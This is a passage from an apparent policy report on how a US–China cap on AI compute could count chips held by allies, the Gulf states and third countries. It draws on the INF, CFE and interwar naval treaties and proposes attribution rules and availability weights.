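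Chancellor Helmut Kohl solved the problem on 26 August by promising to scrap the missiles if the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated theirs. President Reagan supported the promise the same day but insisted that the missiles had never been a matter for the US–Soviet talks (Reagan Library, 1987). A week later, the State Department said that the United States would withdraw the warheads once West Germany had scrapped the launchers, and that it would not negotiate this with Moscow (Los Angeles Times, *Would Remove Warheads on Pershings*, 1987).

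The treaty then dealt with the warheads without naming West Germany. Its elimination protocol (FAS copy) covers the parts of missiles that carry warheads. If a party had chosen on its own to release any of these parts from "existing programs of cooperation", it had to withdraw them to its territory and eliminate them in the last 15 days of the elimination period. Bohlen and colleagues call the separation a "polite fiction". It gave Moscow the result it wanted and let Washington keep its principle, while West Germany kept formal control of the decision.

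A promise of this kind could work for compute when an ally has a small stock and wants the main agreement to succeed. West Germany met both conditions. Without the promise, it would have been the only NATO country left with missiles of this range, and Bohlen and colleagues think its government could not have justified that to the public. An ally with a large and profitable AI industry would be under much less pressure to give up its compute.

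#### Inspections in other countries

The American missiles were in Britain, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands, so Soviet inspectors needed access to countries outside the treaty. The United States signed a separate agreement with all five, and each exchanged diplomatic notes with the Soviet Union to permit inspections. East Germany and Czechoslovakia made similar arrangements for American inspectors. The same approach would be useful for data centres that American or Chinese companies own abroad, because the host country can allow inspections without accepting a cap on its own compute.

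By June 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty, 1,846 of them Soviet. Other countries kept theirs. Russian officials complained about this from 2005 to 2007 and proposed a worldwide ban, but no other country offered to give up its missiles. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019 after the United States withdrew (NTI's *INF Treaty*). The official US reason was that Russia had deployed a missile the treaty banned, though American officials had also complained that China could build such missiles freely. Countries outside the treaty contributed to its end by making both parties less interested in saving it.

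### Two blocs in the CFE Treaty, 1990

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) went furthest in counting allies together. Its 22 signatories were the 16 members of NATO and the six members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. Each group could have up to 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. No country could have more than about a third of the two groups' combined limit, or 13,300 tanks. Within these limits, the members of each group divided its allowance among themselves.

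Equal ceilings for two alliances made sense in November 1990. The Warsaw Pact dissolved eight months later, before the treaty came into force, and the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991. In May 1992, the Soviet successor states in the treaty area divided the Soviet share among themselves. The two groups still remained in the text, because it assigned countries to each group by the alliance treaty they had signed.

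In March 1999, Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO, but their tanks still counted towards the eastern group's limit. The three countries' own limits were 1,730, 835 and 957, a total of 3,522. NATO members could therefore have 23,522 tanks on paper, while the rest of the eastern group could have 16,478. The limits had been equal in 1990 and were now about 1.4 to 1 in NATO's favour, although no country had broken the treaty. NATO's forces were well below their ceilings, so the imbalance was more a political grievance than an immediate military danger.

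In November 1999, the parties signed an adapted treaty that replaced the groups with two limits for each country. A national ceiling limited the country's own forces, wherever they were in the treaty area. A territorial ceiling limited all ground equipment in the country, domestic or foreign. An American tank in Germany would count towards both the American national ceiling and the German territorial one.

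Applied to chips, a national ceiling would count them by owner and a territorial ceiling by location. In the earlier example, the American company's 100,000 chips in Abu Dhabi would count towards both the American national ceiling and the Emirati territorial ceiling. Neither country could then use the arrangement to escape its limit, and a change of alliance would not alter either total. But a territorial ceiling binds the host country, so this system works fully only if the host joins the agreement.

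The adapted treaty never came into force. NATO members would not ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty in 2007 and left in November 2023, after which NATO members suspended the treaty. The parties had found a better counting rule, but by then their other disagreements kept them from adopting it.

### Comparing the six agreements

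| Agreement | Whose weapons counted | Who stayed outside the limits | If outsiders built more | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | Five powers, with the dominions and India under Britain | All other states | A party could call a conference, but changes needed agreement | Japan gave notice in 1934, which ended it for everyone in 1936 |
| London, 1930 | The United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan | France, Italy and all non-signatories | A party could build more after giving notice, and the others could follow in proportion | Expired in 1936 |
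| Anglo-German, 1935 | Germany and the British Commonwealth | France and all other states | The ratio stayed fixed, but Germany could ask for a review | Germany renounced it in 1939 |
| SALT I, 1972 | The United States and the Soviet Union | Britain, France and China | Moscow claimed a right to more submarines, which Washington rejected | Its term ended in 1977, though both sides continued to observe it for a time |
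| INF, 1987 | US and Soviet missiles | Britain, France and China, with West Germany making a parallel promise | No specific rule, only a general right to withdraw | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| CFE, 1990 | NATO and the Warsaw Pact as two groups | Neutral European states | No automatic adjustment | Russia left in 2023 and NATO members suspended it |

The Washington and CFE treaties limited allies or dominions as part of a bloc, and in both cases those countries signed. No allies signed the two US–Soviet agreements, which did not count allied weapons. In 1935, Britain let the dominions' ships count in a deal the dominions had not signed, but this did not restrict them, because a larger Commonwealth fleet only raised Germany's limit. None of the six agreements is a precedent for counting allies' compute against the American limit without the allies' consent, which China might want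 from a bilateral cap.

However, none of the six agreements ended solely because an uncapped outsider grew. More often, a party came to dislike its own limits or its partner's behaviour. This is weak evidence that a US–China cap would survive outsiders' growth, because six cases are few and in most of them the outsiders were much weaker than the strongest party or had little wish to overtake it.

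### Where the comparison with chips fails

Governments owned the battleships, missiles and tanks that these treaties limited, whereas private companies own most AI chips. The 1922 Washington Treaty also did not count merchant ships. Its main rule for them was that they could not be prepared for guns in peacetime, beyond strengthening their decks to carry small ones. AI chips are not divided into military and commercial kinds, so a compute cap would restrict ordinary business in a way that the naval treaties did not.

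Chips are also much easier to share than warships. A battleship handed to another navy was easy to notice, and the Washington powers could ban such transfers with little harm to themselves. A cloud company can move a customer's work from one country to another within minutes, and a ban on renting chips across borders would damage a large industry. In SALT I and the INF talks, the United States argued that British and French missiles were separate from its own arsenal. This was reasonable because Britain and France decided for themselves whether to fire them. The argument is weaker for compute, because an American company can rent chips in France without asking the French government. Beijing could accept that weapons under an ally's control should be counted separately and still argue that this principle does not cover compute that American companies already use.

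The Pershing IA is a closer match to rented chips, because two governments shared control of a single weapon. But that division of control was simple and stable, while a rented chip may change customers within a week.

Chips also lose their value faster than warships did. Under the Washington Treaty, a capital ship was due for replacement 20 years after completion, and work on the new ship could begin in year 17. The parties could therefore expect about three years' warning of a new battleship. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest-built frontier data centre took about four months to construct, and that the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one is 12 months. If the computing capacity the world adds each month keeps doubling every nine months, it would grow more than sixfold during the two years' notice required to terminate the Washington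 Treaty.

Finke considers an agreement between NATO countries and China to limit the compute used to train an AI, and supposes that a non-signatory suddenly acquires enough chips to reach the limit. The signatories would need time to stay ahead of it, so Finke recommends letting a party leave on four months' notice, compared with six months in SALT I. If no such outsider existed, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause. Short notice protects a party from a fast outsider, but it gives the other parties less time to prepare for that party to leave, and a country that regretted signing could use the outsider as an excuse.

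Fast replacement also creates a disposal problem. A party with a fixed stock limit would have to retire old chips to make room for better ones, and the cheapest way to do this would be to sell them abroad. The outsiders' stock would then grow each time a capped party modernised. The naval powers dealt with the same problem by forbidding transfers and requiring each navy to sink old ships, break them up or convert them into targets. Chip owners would probably resist destroying hardware that still had resale value.

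Glitman preferred a complete ban on the INF missiles partly because it was easier to check. If each side could keep 100, an inspector who saw a missile would have to work out whether it was the 101st, but under a ban any missile would be a violation. A compute cap cannot go to zero, so inspectors would always have to count.

Advanced AI chips are easier to control than warships in one respect, because few countries today can make them. France and Italy could build cruisers in their own shipyards, so the parties to the 1930 treaty could only respond by building more themselves. The Washington powers' rules on building ships for outsiders covered a small part of the world's naval construction, but similar rules on chip exports would cover most of the compute that an outsider could obtain.

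## Whether to count Europe and other US allies with the United States

The Soviet Union argued for years that British and French nuclear forces should count with American ones. China could make the same argument about compute in Europe, Japan or South Korea. A practical test of this argument is whether Washington could use an ally's compute, or deny it to China, when it needed to.

The availability weight turns the first half of that test into a number:

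bloc total = US compute + the sum of (each ally's compute × its availability weight)

Suppose the United States has 69 per cent of the world's compute, China 15, Europe 5 and all other countries 11, roughly the shares that Europe 2031 projects for 2031.

| Who counts with the United States | Bloc total | Ratio to China |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 69 | 4.6 |
| Europe at a weight of one half | 71.5 | 4.8 |
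| Europe in full | 74 | 4.9 |
| Every other country in full | 85 | 5.7 |

The last row is an upper limit because "every other country" includes Brazil, India and the Gulf states, which are not US treaty allies. Adding Europe alone changes the ratio by only 7 per cent, much less than switching between gigawatts and H100-equivalents to measure China's compute.

### Use and denial

Keeping Europe's compute from China changes the US–China ratio more than letting the United States use it. If Chinese companies could rent all of Europe's compute, China would have 20 units and the ratio would fall to 3.5. Keeping them out brings the ratio back to 4.6, and letting the United States use the same chips adds only another 0.3. China's total is much smaller, so a one-unit change in it affects the ratio more. Chips that Washington can keep from China but can't use itself should count for neither party.

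How heavily to count allied compute also depends on whether there is a military crisis. In normal times, an American company needs only a contract to rent chips in Frankfurt, but in a crisis the German government might want those chips for itself or refuse to let American forces use them. China would probably care most about the compute that the United States could gather in the weeks or months after a cap broke down, so a weight for allied compute based on ordinary commerce would be too high.

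Negotiators must also avoid counting chips twice. If American companies own 3 of Europe's 5 units, an ownership rule already includes those 3 in the American total, so the weight should apply only to the other 2. Under a location rule, the weight applies to all 5. In that case, if the American-owned chips had a weight of 0.9 and the others 0.2, Europe would add 3.1 units to the American total, an average weight of 0.62.

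### Why an ally's gain can count as one's own

The political scientist Joanne Gowa argued in 1989 that trade affects security as well as wealth. A country that gets richer through trade can spend more on its military, so a government has reason to welcome an ally's gains from trade and worry about a rival's.

Snidal's result that adding states softens the rivalry depends on third states being separate competitors. In the earlier four-state example, where the United States gained 6 points and China 3, China's relative gain at r = 1 was 1 because it moved ahead of two outsiders. But if the outsiders are American allies and China sees all three as one rival, its relative gain is 3 − 6 = −3, the same as with two states. If each ally also gains a point, the figure is −5.

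With the shares in the table, China would accept the same deal at an r of up to 0.62 if it regards all third states as independent. That limit drops to 0.57 if China counts Europe as part of an American bloc, and to 0.50, the two-state figure, if it counts all third states as part of that bloc.

Counting allies with the United States also changes who should worry about uncapped third states. If the cap freezes American and Chinese compute while Europe's grows from 5 units to 15, and all of Europe's compute is available to the United States, the bloc's compute rises from 4.9 to 5.6 times China's. Beijing would have much more reason than Washington to object to that growth.

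Gowa's argument is weaker for an ally that might leave. She thought alliances were more dependable when allies had fewer alternatives, as they do with two great powers rather than several. The case for treating Europe as part of an American bloc therefore depends partly on whether Europe could become an AI power in its own right.

### Evidence for a bloc

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, is the fullest proposal for a bloc. It proposes that the United States lead a "loose network" of democracies that build, deploy and govern advanced AI together. Part of its case is that power is getting scarce at American sites and local opposition to data centres is growing, while the United States, its main allies and India together generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States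 alone. It also argues that technologically strong democracies make America stronger, which is essentially Gowa's point applied to data centres.

Some advise building in allied countries. If a cap counted chips only by location, doing so would also keep new American chips from counting toward the American limit.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) also describes the compute lead as shared by democracies. However, it cites an estimate that the United States alone would have an 11-to-1 advantage over China if Washington tightened its controls. Allies appear in its argument mainly as makers of chips and chipmaking equipment. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in those controls.

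The research firm Rhodium Group goes further and measures the allies as a unit. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put the United States in a "G7+" with the other G7 countries, the whole EU, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel. They think only a coalition can match China's scale.

In an August 2025 joint statement with Washington, the EU said it would buy $40 billion of American AI chips and adopt US security standards to prevent leakage to "destinations of concern" (Bermingham 2025, *EU to curb AI chip flows to China*). That would pay for 1.3 million H100s at about $31,000 each. The security standards are evidence that Europe would help keep chips from China, but they don't give the United States any right to use the chips Europe buys.

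The same is true of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative that began in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI. After its June 2026 summit, it included 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan (Bean, *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*). On 15 November, ten members signed a broader San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure. They were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (Combs 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*).

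The signatories proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and technology security (Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026)). None of the five is about sharing compute in a crisis. The declaration creates no treaty-like obligations or automatic trade bans (Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026)).

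Membership of Pax Silica would be a poor basis for availability weights. Canada, a close treaty ally, is not a member. EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan joined in June and three weeks later became a founding signatory of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a Chinese-led body based in Shanghai. Another grouping, Rhodium's G7+, includes Canada and Mexico but not India or the Emirates. A treaty would have to name the allies it meant, because the word "allies" alone would invite a dispute over which list applied.

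### Evidence for independence

Europe's reliance on American technology gives Washington influence, but it also gives Europeans a reason to reduce that reliance. In 2026, a few days after launching its Fable 5 model, Anthropic abruptly suspended it for all users under US export controls because someone had found a way around its safeguards. Goujon and colleagues report a backlash from industry and from middle powers, which saw that they could lose access to American AI overnight. Open-weight models became more attractive, since users can run them on their own hardware and nobody can revoke them.

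The same problem affects cloud services. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that a data centre built abroad by an American company is still largely run by foreigners from the host country's point of view, and that a country without its own compute could lose access in a crisis. But the host government can tax the operator, inspect the site and require some data to stay in the country. The researchers think even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could give the countries hosting it real leverage if they could credibly threaten to take it offline. This is a strong reason not to give American-owned chips in Europe a weight of 1 when estimating how much compute Washington could use in an emergency.

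A more ambitious plan would make some allies competitors at the frontier. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that mid-sized economies, which they call "bridge powers", train frontier models together. They argue that these countries must otherwise either depend on American or Chinese systems or fall behind by avoiding them. The partnership could start by renting compute, but would aim to minimise its use of chips located outside its members' territory or owned by foreign companies.

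If the partnership worked, its compute should get an availability weight near zero. The partnership would also be outside the cap and able to train the kind of model the cap was meant to delay.

The proposal is far from its goal. Abecassis and colleagues give figures for October 2025 of 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the rest of the G7. These totals can cover only a small part of the world's stock, which was about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year, but they suggest that the other six G7 countries together had about a third of China's compute. The proposal relies on pooling that compute and attracting researchers home. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

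Money is a harder constraint. The same paper projects that the hardware for the leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025. It argues that good methods can partly replace spending, citing DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, whose models came close to the frontier for less money. That may be enough to keep the partnership a few months behind the leaders, but it is a weaker reason to expect the partnership to pass them.

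### What the EU has, and who could sign for it

The EU hosts less than 5 per cent of the world's high-performance AI compute, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Together, all the major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe appear to have less computing power than one site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

Slow construction is a large part of the reason. The Carnegie researchers modelled a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries and found that a one-year delay would cost the American one about $550 million, or 5.5 per cent of its lifetime value, which is more than a doubling of electricity prices would cost it. Germany had the longest delays and came last.

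The EU's main response is a plan for "AI gigafactories", large computing sites that it would fund with member states and private investors. It first promised up to five, each with around 100,000 AI chips. By late 2026 the number had risen to seven, but none had an operator. EconoTimes reports that the call for bids opened on 30 July and that the EU's supercomputing agency expects to choose the winners in early 2027. The sites are due to start operating within 18 months of that choice, so the first might not open until the second half of 2028.

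If seven gigafactories each held 100,000 chips twice as fast as an H100, they would add 1.4 million H100-equivalents, about 28 per cent of what Google alone owned at the end of 2025. The Commission expects up to €10 billion of public money to attract at least €20 billion from investors. Spread evenly, €30 billion would provide about €4.3 billion per site, far below the projected cost of a leading cluster in 2028. The gigafactories could give Europe's researchers and companies dependable compute, but they are unlikely by themselves to make Europe a rival to the United States or China.

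European sites would also probably run on American chips. Mistral trained the public preview of its Mistral Large 4 model on 3,800 Nvidia processors in its European data centres. The US government could stop Nvidia from selling Mistral more processors, but it could not order Mistral to hand over the ones it already has.

Private projects matter more for Europe's total. Europe 2031 forecasts that capacity will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031, with 37 per cent of it in France. Because the rest of the world is building too, Europe's share would peak at 8 per cent in 2028 and then fall to slightly above 5 per cent. The forecast assumes that companies complete most of the projects they have announced, which may be optimistic.

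The paper also describes a path on which Europe triples its share of compute to 15 per cent by 2031. The American share would fall by about 9 percentage points and China's by 1.5. American compute would then be about 4.4 times China's, or 5.6 times if Europe's were added to it. Europe's availability weight would matter far more than it does at a 5 per cent share.

The EU is an awkward treaty partner. In June 2026 its executive, the European Commission, signed the original Pax Silica declaration for the bloc. Member states authorised the Commission to negotiate the San Francisco Declaration on 11 November, but on 15 November it still lacked authority to sign, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times and Euronews. American officials expected the Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands to sign later that week.

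Besides the disagreements over timing, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) describes concerns among member states about vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and the EU's freedom to write its own rules. Some feared that loose definitions of sensitive technology would let the United States press them into new restrictions. A footnote in the final text explains that, for some participants, superintelligence simply means artificial intelligence.

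A binding cap would be harder to approve than a political declaration. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so a limit on European compute might need the approval of all 27 governments as well as the EU. The limit would still not cover Britain and Norway, which are outside the EU but included in Europe 2031's figures for Europe.

### Britain, Japan and South Korea

These three governments can sign for themselves, and all signed the San Francisco Declaration. They have little compute relative to their importance to the AI industry.

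Britain is creating AI Growth Zones, where data centres get cheaper electricity and faster planning decisions. The government hopes to connect some sites to the grid up to five years sooner. Japan has plans for data centres of several hundred megawatts.

South Korea had no large, publicly known AI cluster operating as of June 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Developers have announced projects of 3 gigawatts and 1 gigawatt there, together twice the capacity that Europe 2031 expects all of Europe to have at the end of 2026. Even if both are finished by 2031, they would make up only about 1 per cent of the projected world total. For now, Japan and South Korea matter to a cap mainly because they make chip equipment and memory.

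### What China and the United States would probably want

Neither government appears to have said publicly whether allied compute should count under a cap. Their statements about blocs indicate their general attitudes, but not the terms they would accept.

China's Foreign Ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration by calling AI a common asset of humanity and opposing ideological lines and exclusive blocs, according to *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. The newspaper also cites a CSIS finding that many middle powers are "joining everything" instead of choosing sides.

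Chinese negotiators would probably still want some allowance for allied compute, for the same reason that Soviet negotiators wanted one for British and French submarines. Their government's rhetoric would make that allowance harder to argue for. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes a Chinese expert who doubts that Pax Silica can become a stable framework, because the United States does not treat its allies as equals. It also mentions French complaints that the initiative would "colonize Europe". American negotiators could cite both as evidence that Europe's compute is not at Washington's disposal.

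US negotiators would probably say that allied compute has nothing to do with American power, because the United States refused to count allied weapons in SALT and INF, and because allies would resent a deal that treated their data centres as American property. Beijing could respond by quoting Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica. He wants "American-led systems" to be "the global default", according to remarks published by the Hudson Institute, and has described the security of AI technology and infrastructure as a responsibility that Pax Silica's signatories share.

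Counting allies at full weight would also give Washington a reason to limit their computing power. Suppose the treaty limited the United States and Europe together to 74 units, and Europe grew from 5 to 15. American compute would have to fall from 69 to 59. If Europe instead had a weight of 0.2 and the limit were 70, American compute would have to fall only to 67.

On present evidence, a low weight is reasonable for compute that allied companies and governments own and use themselves. Chips in allied countries that American companies own or use should count in full as American chips under the attribution rule. This would cover most of what China could reasonably fear without requiring Europe to accept that its own compute belongs to a bloc.

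If China insisted on more, the United States would give up least by accepting a higher Chinese limit that did not mention Europe, as with the Soviet ceiling in SALT I. With an agreed US-to-Chinese ratio of 4.6 to 1, counting Europe in full would mean either raising China's allowance from 15 units to 16.1 or cutting the American one from 69 to 64.

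## How to count compute in the Gulf states and Russia

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia plan to build more AI compute than most of America's treaty allies, and nearly all the chips will be American. Neither country has a mutual defence pact with the United States like NATO's. The United States made the Emirates a Major Defense Partner in 2024 and Saudi Arabia a major non-NATO ally in 2025, but these designations give them easier access to arms and training without committing the United States to fight for them. Russia is close to China, under American sanctions and short of AI chips. Neither adding the Gulf states to the American total nor adding Russia to the Chinese total fits the facts well.

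### What exists in the Gulf and what is only planned

In May 2025, the presidents of the UAE and the United States launched a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, an AI company backed by the Abu Dhabi government, leads the project with American partners. In late October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described the campus as planned, with the first 200 megawatts due to start operating by the end of the year.

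Humain, Saudi Arabia's equivalent of G42, plans more than 6 gigawatts, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Its nearer plans are much smaller. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain will install about 27,000 Nvidia chips and up to 84 megawatts in phases, starting in the last quarter of 2026.

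| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Due to start by the end of 2026 | 200 megawatts | First phase of 84 megawatts |
| Chips licensed in November 2025 | 35,000 for G42 | 35,000 for Humain |
| Announced | 5 gigawatts | More than 6 gigawatts |

The licensed chips are Nvidia GB300s, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so each company's licence covers nearly 90,000 H100-equivalents. A data centre needs roughly 2 to 3 kilowatts per GB300, so a gigawatt can power about 1 million H100-equivalents. The chips under each licence would use about a tenth of a gigawatt. The whole Abu Dhabi campus would hold around 5 million H100-equivalents, as much as Google owned at the end of 2025 and more than twice China's stock at the time, including smuggled chips.

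The Abu Dhabi campus will make up a smaller share of the world's AI compute when it is finished than it would today. Europe 2031 expects the world to have about 370 gigawatts of AI compute in 2031. The Gulf projects it lists add up to 8.5 gigawatts, or 2.3 per cent of that, and it warns that projects of several gigawatts are more likely to be delayed or cancelled in the Gulf than in the United States or Europe. One reason is the fighting between the United States and Iran. State-backed companies kept working on the campus through it but had to take measures to protect their workers, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. In an April newsletter, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

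But the same campus would matter far more under a cap. If the United States stayed at 12 million H100-equivalents and China at 4 million, a campus of 5 million in Abu Dhabi would exceed China's whole allowance.

### Who would own and use the chips

Much of the planned compute is for American companies. Under the 2025 deal, the Emirates could import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to Egan's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025). A fifth of them would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building there, Reuters reported at the time. In Saudi Arabia, an unnamed American customer will take 50 of Humain's 84 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2025) describes two larger plans. Humain and xAI would build a site of at least 500 megawatts, partly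 to train xAI's Grok models, and Amazon's cloud division would "deploy and manage" up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh.

An attribution rule based only on who owns the chips, and not on who manages them, might assign all 150,000 to Saudi Arabia. Humain is a Saudi company that belonged to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund until the state oil company, Aramco, bought 49 per cent of it for $2.6 billion, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026).

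Both countries also want customers of their own. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible Emirati export. A company that sells compute abroad will want as few restrictions as possible on who can buy it.

### What the American licences require

American policy on chip exports to the Gulf has changed direction several times. The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited each Gulf state to about 50,000 H100s. In May 2025, Washington agreed to about 500,000 chips a year for the Emirates alone. In November 2025, it approved 35,000 each for G42 and Humain, provided that both met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls on the department to publish those requirements. Beijing would also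 want them published before accepting any judgment about whether a Gulf data centre was independent of Washington.

The Emirates then got much better terms than Saudi Arabia. Under a July 2026 rule, set out in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), three groups of buyers there no longer need a licence for advanced AI chips:

- **Emirati government agencies**, including the armed forces but not state-owned companies or contractors.
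- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries:** Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.
- **G42 and its subsidiary Core42**, but only until 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or Washington approves them again.

The exemption applies only if the recipient and every end user are on the approved list, and other American restrictions on uses and users still apply. Everyone else in the Emirates still needs a licence. The rule does not limit the number of chips. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, links the change to the Emirates' growing role in American strategy towards Iran and to the revenue it would bring American technology companies.

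The April deadline could change which country a large number of chips count towards. If G42 becomes American, an ownership rule would count all its chips towards the United States, although they would stay in Abu Dhabi and might keep the same users. If G42 moved its headquarters to the United States but its controlling shareholders stayed in Abu Dhabi, it would count as American under a test based on headquarters but not under one based on the ultimate parent.

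Critics think the rule is too generous. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the rule's national security risks (ChinaTechNews.com, *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*, 2026). *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports fears that G42 could rent its computing power to Beijing. Congress may also tighten export controls. Hancock describes a push to add several chip-control bills to the annual defence act, after a scandal that forced out Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026.

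### How compute could move to the Gulf and then change sides

If the cap counted chips by location, the July rule would let a capped American company keep adding chips abroad. Microsoft, for example, could send its next 500,000 chips to a subsidiary in Abu Dhabi without a licence. If American companies filled the 5-gigawatt campus this way, they would add 5 million H100-equivalents to their 12 million at home. They would then have 17 million against China's 4 million, a ratio of 4.25 to 1 instead of 3 to 1.

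An ownership rule would stop this, unless G42 bought the chips and rented them to Microsoft. Humain's American customers already plan to get their compute in a similar way, so the test has to cover users as well as owners.

Chips that a Gulf company owns could also change users. If an American customer's contract expired, for example, G42 might rent the chips to a Chinese company willing to pay more. Suppose 1 million H100-equivalents in Abu Dhabi moved from American users to Chinese ones. The ratio in use would fall from 13:4 (3.25 to 1) to 12:5 (2.4 to 1). This changes the balance more than shutting down the same chips would, because one side loses them and the other gains them.

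American rules forbid such a rental above a low threshold, and Washington could respond by refusing to sell G42 any more chips. Without a cap, this threat is powerful. Europe 2031 puts the growth of the world's AI compute at about 2.2-fold a year, so a country cut off with 3 per cent of the total would have 1.4 per cent after a year and 0.6 per cent after two. A freeze on American and Chinese stocks would remove much of that pressure, because the million chips in Abu Dhabi would stay equal to a quarter of China's allowance until they wore out. Washington could still bargain with its software, spare parts and military support, but the Gulf would have less to lose by defecting than it would without a cap.

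The record suggests that US pressure can work. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that G42's investment arm had sold its stakes in Chinese companies to satisfy Washington. Saudi Arabia has committed itself less fully to the United States. It has agreements with China on defence technology, and Aramco talks openly about using DeepSeek's models, according to Fortune (2025). But running a Chinese model on Saudi chips gives China no compute, so a treaty should not count it as Chinese compute. Humain's other chip deals also offer little independence from Washington, because the suppliers Fortune lists (AMD, Qualcomm and Groq) are all American.

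### Three ways to count the Gulf

American strategists disagree about whether to treat Gulf compute as American. The Middle East Institute sees partnerships there as a way to expand America's "aggregate compute capacity" and outscale China. Beijing could cite that argument for adding the Gulf to the American total. Egan also supports the partnerships, but wants safeguards so that the Gulf states don't overtake the United States. That concern implies that the Gulf states are competitors, so their chips can't be counted entirely as American.

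Suppose the Gulf has 2 million H100-equivalents, of which American companies own and use 1.2 million and Gulf companies own 0.8 million. The American limit is 12 million and China has 4 million. A treaty could count all 2 million with the United States, split them by owner, or give the Gulf a separate limit of 2 million that covers every chip there. The last two columns show the ratio of compute in use, depending on whom the Gulf-owned chips end up working for:

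| Treatment | American compute allowed outside the Gulf (millions) | Ratio if Gulf-owned chips work for the US | Ratio if they work for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all with the US | 10.0 | 3.00 | 2.33 |
| Split by owner | 10.8 | 3.20 | 2.50 |
| Separate Gulf limit | 12.0 | 3.50 | 2.75 |

**Counting everything with the United States** suits Beijing best, since it would never face more than the agreed 3-to-1 ratio. Washington would object that it was giving up 800,000 chips elsewhere for chips it doesn't own and might lose. Abu Dhabi and Riyadh would object even more strongly, because every chip they bought would take one away from an American company, and American companies would therefore lobby against selling to them. Beijing might have a smaller reservation, because it would be conceding in writing that the Gulf, where Chinese companies also want customers, belonged to the American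 camp.

**Splitting by owner** is easier to defend, because only chips owned by a party's own companies count toward its cap. China could object that G42 isn't really independent as long as Washington approves every end user. The United States would worry that Gulf-owned compute could grow without limit. Both sides would also have to agree in advance on what happens if G42 becomes an American company.

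**A separate Gulf limit** would deal with that growth, but as described here it would also give American companies an extra 1.2 million chips outside their own cap. Beijing would notice that immediately. Washington would dislike giving China a say over American exports, and the Gulf states would see the limit as a ceiling that two other countries had negotiated for them, much like the quotas in the Diffusion Rule.

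A combination looks better than any of the three options. Chips that American companies own or use would count towards the American limit, as in allied countries, and a separate Gulf ceiling would apply only to the rest. Most of the planned capacity would then fall under the cap, because American companies are due to use so much of it, and the Gulf states would still have a stock of their own. With a ceiling of 0.8 million, the ratios would be the same as for a split by owner, but they could not change as Gulf companies bought more chips. The Gulf states would not have to sign anything at first, because the United States could promise not to export beyond the ceiling and China could make the same promise about Huawei's chips.

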